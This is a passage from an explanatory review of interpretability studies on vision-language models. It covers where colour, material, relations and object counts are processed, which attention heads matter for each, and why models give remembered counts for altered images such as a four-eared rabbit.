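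The order changes less than this suggests, since the rank correlation between the two crossover columns is 0.79. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.09, so a model that favours the picture on colour does not reliably do so on size. With only seven models, neither figure is precise.

The size results also depend heavily on wording. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, the leading answer agreed with the original result in only 48% to 54% of cases, far less often than when they reworded the colour question. They attribute this to keyword matching rather than real comparison. However, a model that ignored the word "smaller" and always favoured the same object should produce agreement close to 0% or 100%, depending on how the researchers labelled the answers. Agreement near 50% looks more like an unreliable response to the reversed question. Under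 either explanation, the crossover for size may not mark the point where a model compares two objects. The researchers ran their probes and patching experiments only on colour, so they have no other evidence about where that comparison happens.

### Editing one property at a time

Wang and colleagues used a single procedure, V-SEAM, to compare attributes, objects and relations. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses a projector, and InstructBLIP-7B, which uses cross-attention, with 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA.

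| Level | Task | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | colour | Is the shirt blue? | 1,500 |
| Attribute | material | Is the chair made of wood? | 1,300 |
| Object | animals, vehicles, indoor objects | Is there a dog in this picture? | 4,902 |
| Relation | position | Is the man right of the horse? | 1,950 |
| Relation | action | Is the woman holding the skis? | 2,995 |

They edited each image in three steps:

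1. GPT-4o rewrote the question with one property changed, for example from wood to metal.
2. A segmentation tool outlined the relevant region, using a box from the dataset or from an object detector.
3. An image editor called PowerPaint repainted that region to match the new question.

The researchers compared the CLIP features of the original and edited images to check how much else had changed. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 for colour edits, compared with 0.69 when a diffusion model redrew the whole image and 0.60 when they masked the region. Edits to actions averaged 0.85, so they changed more of the image than colour edits did. Differences between the levels may therefore partly reflect how large the edits were.

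They then ran the model on the edited image and patched in the outputs of attention or MLP sublayers from the original. They scored each patch by how much it raised the correct answer's logit. Unlike a logit difference, this score also rises when a patch raises the logits of "yes" and "no" equally. Information about objects mattered in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15.

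At the last token, the most influential attention sublayer was in layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 13 of InstructBLIP. The most influential MLPs came later, in layers 18 and 23. With the logit lens, attention outputs in LLaVA's layers 16 to 25 favoured words such as "wood" and "material", while MLP outputs favoured the answer itself. The researchers conclude that attention retrieves the evidence and MLPs turn it into a decision. In a yes/no question, the model has to convert "wood" into "yes". MLPs may matter less for a question like "What is the color of the dog?", which doesn't need that conversion.

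### Which heads the tasks share

To find important heads, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They measured the change in the correct answer's probability:

$$\Delta p_h = p(\text{correct} \mid \text{head } h \text{ replaced}) - p(\text{correct})$$

For each task, the ten positive heads are those whose replacement lowered this probability most on questions the model had answered correctly, and the ten negative heads are those whose replacement raised it most on questions the model had got wrong. Two random sets of ten would share almost no heads. The positive heads in the published lists overlap as follows.

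| Tasks compared | Heads shared in LLaVA-1.5 | Heads shared in InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and material | 3 | 2 |
| Colour and each object task | 1–2 | 0 |
| Colour and each relation task | 0–1 | 0 |
| Material and each object task | 0–2 | 2 |
| Material and each relation task | 1–2 | 2 |
| Animals and vehicles | 6 | 4 |
| Position and action | 2 | 7 |

The researchers conclude that tasks at the same level share positive heads and tasks at different levels mostly do not. This fits the results for colour fairly well, but not those for material. In InstructBLIP, material shares two heads with every other task, including colour. Even in LLaVA, only three of the ten colour heads are also material heads, so there is little evidence that one group of heads handles attributes in general.

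LLaVA's ten colour heads do not include head 6 of layer 19, which stood out in Yu and Ananiadou's analysis of answers about images. This may be because Yu and Ananiadou asked open questions instead of yes/no questions.

Negative heads overlap more across tasks. Head 11 in each of LLaVA's last three layers is negative for all seven. The researchers interpret such heads as sources of misleading signals across different kinds of visual content. Because every question has a yes/no answer, these heads might instead push the model towards one answer regardless of the image.

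Wang and colleagues also describe positive and negative heads as mutually exclusive, but four of InstructBLIP's ten positive heads for colour are also listed as negative for colour. This could happen if these heads strengthen whichever answer already has the highest probability. In LLaVA, head 29 of layer 11 is positive for colour and negative for material. It may carry colour information that helps with colour questions but interferes with questions about material.

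### Amplifying and damping the heads

Then, while the models answered, the researchers multiplied the output of each positive head by $1 + \lambda_h$ and that of each negative head by $1 - \lambda_h$, where $\lambda_h$ is the head's importance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | Normal accuracy | Positive heads removed | Negative heads removed | Both groups rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
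| LLaVA-1.5, colour | 76.1% | 74.4% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, material | 78.8% | 75.6% | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, position | 77.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% | 88.9% |
| InstructBLIP, colour | 77.5% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| InstructBLIP, material | 81.4% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| InstructBLIP, position | 87.6% | 71.9% | 95.6% | 96.8% |

Across all seven tasks, rescaling raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. Removing ten random heads changed the results in the table by at most 1.1 points. The gains from rescaling are probably overestimated, because the researchers tested the models on the same questions they had used to choose the heads. When they chose LLaVA's heads using only 10% of the questions, the gain fell from 4.1 to 1.6 points on colour and from 11.1 to 5.6 on position. A smaller sample makes the choice of heads less reliable, which could explain part of the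 drop.

Rescaling also slightly improved accuracy on open colour questions from COCO-QA, from 80.5% to 82.4% in LLaVA and from 65.5% to 68.5% in InstructBLIP. Some of the heads must therefore do more than bias the answer towards "yes" or "no".

Removing the positive heads reduced colour accuracy by only about 2 points in either model, compared with almost 16 for position in InstructBLIP. Most of the ability to check a colour evidently does not depend on these ten heads. This fits the results for recoloured strawberries, where answers that named the visible colour were also hard to disrupt.

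### How a model counts dots

Counting requires the model to combine information from several places. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using pictures of one to ten black dots on a white background. The model gave the right number for 76% of the pictures. For activation patching, they made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout.

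Before layer 15, patching all the image tokens usually changed the answer to the other image's number. This is almost unavoidable because only the image differs between the two runs, so the later layers are more informative. From layer 15, the effect of patching the image tokens fell sharply, while the effect of patching the last token rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the words of the question had almost no effect at any layer, which suggests that the number reaches the last token directly from the image.

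The timing resembles that for colour in Qwen2-VL-7B, which also has 28 layers. In that model, Cui and colleagues could transfer the colour through the last token from layer 23. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed the same pattern for counting as Qwen2.5-VL. In LLaVA-1.5, the effect of the image tokens declined without a matching rise at the last token, but the model counted only 24% of the dot images correctly, so there may have been little counting to trace.

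### Reading the output of counting heads

Che and colleagues then patched one head at a time. For 43 of the 784 heads (5.5%), this changed the logit difference by more than 0.05. To interpret the heads, they developed HeadLens, an extension of the logit lens. If $u_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream in layer $l$, HeadLens computes

$$\mathrm{HeadLens}(u_h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(E_u (A_l u_h + b_l)\right)$$

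Here $E_u$ is the unembedding matrix. The researchers trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ once per layer to predict the model's final answer from the layer's total attention output. An earlier method, AttentionLens, trains a separate translation for every head. With this method, most heads in the second half of the network appear to predict the answer, because each translation can extract information that the head does not pass on in that form. HeadLens picks out fewer heads, although both methods pick out heads 24 to 26 in layer 26.

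HeadLens adds the same bias term $b_l$ to every head in a layer, and the researchers trained HeadLens on counting images. A head with a weak output could therefore appear to favour number words simply because of $b_l$.

They propose four groups of heads:

- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and favour words for colour and shape.
- Cross-modal routing heads, mainly in layers 18 to 24, read from the image and pass on information about number. Head 23 in layer 19 puts about half of its attention on the image, and its top word in one example is the Chinese word for "three".
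- Counting aggregation heads, in late layers, read mostly from text positions and write the number. The most important is head 26 in layer 26, which puts only 3% of its attention on the image. Its top word is the correct number 55% of the time.
- Two awareness heads seem to respond to whether there is an object and how hard the counting is. For a single dot, one of them favours "unnecessary" alongside the number words, and for larger counts it favours Chinese words for "difficult".

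The evidence is strongest for the aggregation heads, because patching them has large effects and their outputs match the correct number. However, the cutoff for this group is low. A head qualifies if its top word is correct more than 10% of the time, and always giving the same number would score 10% if the ten counts were equally common. The idea that a head estimates difficulty is based mainly on the words HeadLens returns.

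The four groups suggest a sequence in which early heads extract visual features, middle heads move information to the last token, and late heads produce the number. The researchers tested the heads individually, so the connections between the groups remain a hypothesis. Path patching from a routing head to an aggregation head could test whether the aggregation head uses the routing head's output.

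### Do counting and colour use the same heads?

Che and colleagues also ranked heads on several tasks by how much mean-ablating each head lowered the answer's logit. They compared the top 20 heads for each task by IoU, without the correction for chance that Nikankin and colleagues used. Counting overlapped by more than 33%, or at least 10 heads, with the tasks that required more reasoning. Naming a colour had minimal overlap with any other task. They conclude that naming a colour relies on perception alone, whereas counting uses heads that support visual reasoning in general.

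Other explanations are possible. The colour task showed a single polygon on a white canvas. If many heads can supply such an obvious colour, removing any one of them will have little effect, and which heads rank in the top 20 will be partly arbitrary. The answer format may also matter. Heads that produce numbers could be important for both counting and mathematics even if the two tasks involve different reasoning.

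A training experiment offers some independent support. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic counting images and adjusting its attention raised average accuracy on three general benchmarks by 1.54 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the colours and shapes of single polygons lowered the average by 0.3 points, although accuracy rose to 100% on colour and from 78.1% to 99.8% on shape. Fine-tuning on counting without the attention adjustments still raised the benchmark average by about 1.0 point.

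The two kinds of training were not closely matched. The counting version used 8,000 images, compared with 4,960 for colour and shape, and trained different parts of the model. The model also had less to learn about shape than the scores suggest. Before training, it misidentified every diamond, and these mistakes may account for over half its errors on the eight shapes. Because the polygons were randomly rotated, some of the diamond mistakes could come from confusing the names "diamond" and "square".

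### Counting the ears on a four-eared rabbit

The count shown in an image can also conflict with the count a model remembers. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of generated images, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. Each question offered four possible counts. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for only 11.4%, so memory seems to explain most of the errors.

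Newer models have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, and Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open-weight model on the altered images, reached 64.6%.

The results for colour are very different. On Visual CounterFact, recolouring an object reduced accuracy on questions about its visible colour by at most about 4 points. The two studies used different models and question formats, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. It may be partly due to the difference between the tasks. Almost every patch of a blue strawberry shows the unusual colour, whereas each ear of a four-eared rabbit looks normal and only the number of ears is unusual.

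Missing parts caused more errors than added ones. When a part such as a leg was missing, the models gave the usual count in 64% to 67% of cases, compared with 22% to 36% when parts were added. No image patch shows a missing leg, so the model has less visual evidence against the usual count.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested what makes models give the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must recognise the subject from the image. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did telling the models that some images had been altered. Letting four models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Each of these changes left most of the gap.

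The researchers then measured attention from the last token to the counted parts. It was 35% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20% higher in Gemma-3-4B. The type of image could explain part of this difference, since images with missing parts produce more errors and contain less to attend to.

To test whether attention has a causal effect, they increased selected heads' attention to the counted parts two- or threefold, much as Gupta and colleagues had increased attention to the whole image. In some versions, they blocked these heads from attending to the rest of the image.

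Accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of only 3.3 points across the 14 open-weight models, even though the researchers supplied the location of the parts and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. The models had therefore encoded usable evidence for some of the images they got wrong, but the gain is less than a tenth of the gap. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the number is present. They took image tokens from models that almost never reported the correct, unusual number of legs, and used them to redraw the animals with that number.

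### Shared and specific parts

Colour and count seem to take similar routes through the model. In Qwen models, information about both moves from the image tokens to the last token in the middle and later layers, and can get there without passing through the question tokens. Other attributes may be processed in different layers from colour. V-SEAM places attributes and relations in the same range of layers, whereas *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* found effects in later layers for spatial relations than for colour. Veikherman and colleagues could read an object's material from the image tokens in earlier layers than its colour.

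The heads that favour memory over the picture may also affect answers about several attributes, since Lietzow and colleagues found most of the same heads when they used WHOOPS! images, which conflict with memory in varied ways. Nobody has tested whether the same heads make a model answer "two" when asked how many ears a four-eared rabbit has.

The heads that produce the answer seem more specific to one attribute. Late counting heads write numbers, and most of LLaVA's important heads for colour differ from those for material. But which heads are identified also depends on the images, the wording and the form of the answer, which nearly always changed along with the attribute. A fairer comparison would use the same images for every attribute and ask open questions about the colour, material, shape and number of the same objects. One image might show two red wooden cubes beside a blue metal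 ball. Researchers could then remove the heads that matter for each question in turn and measure the effect on the other three.
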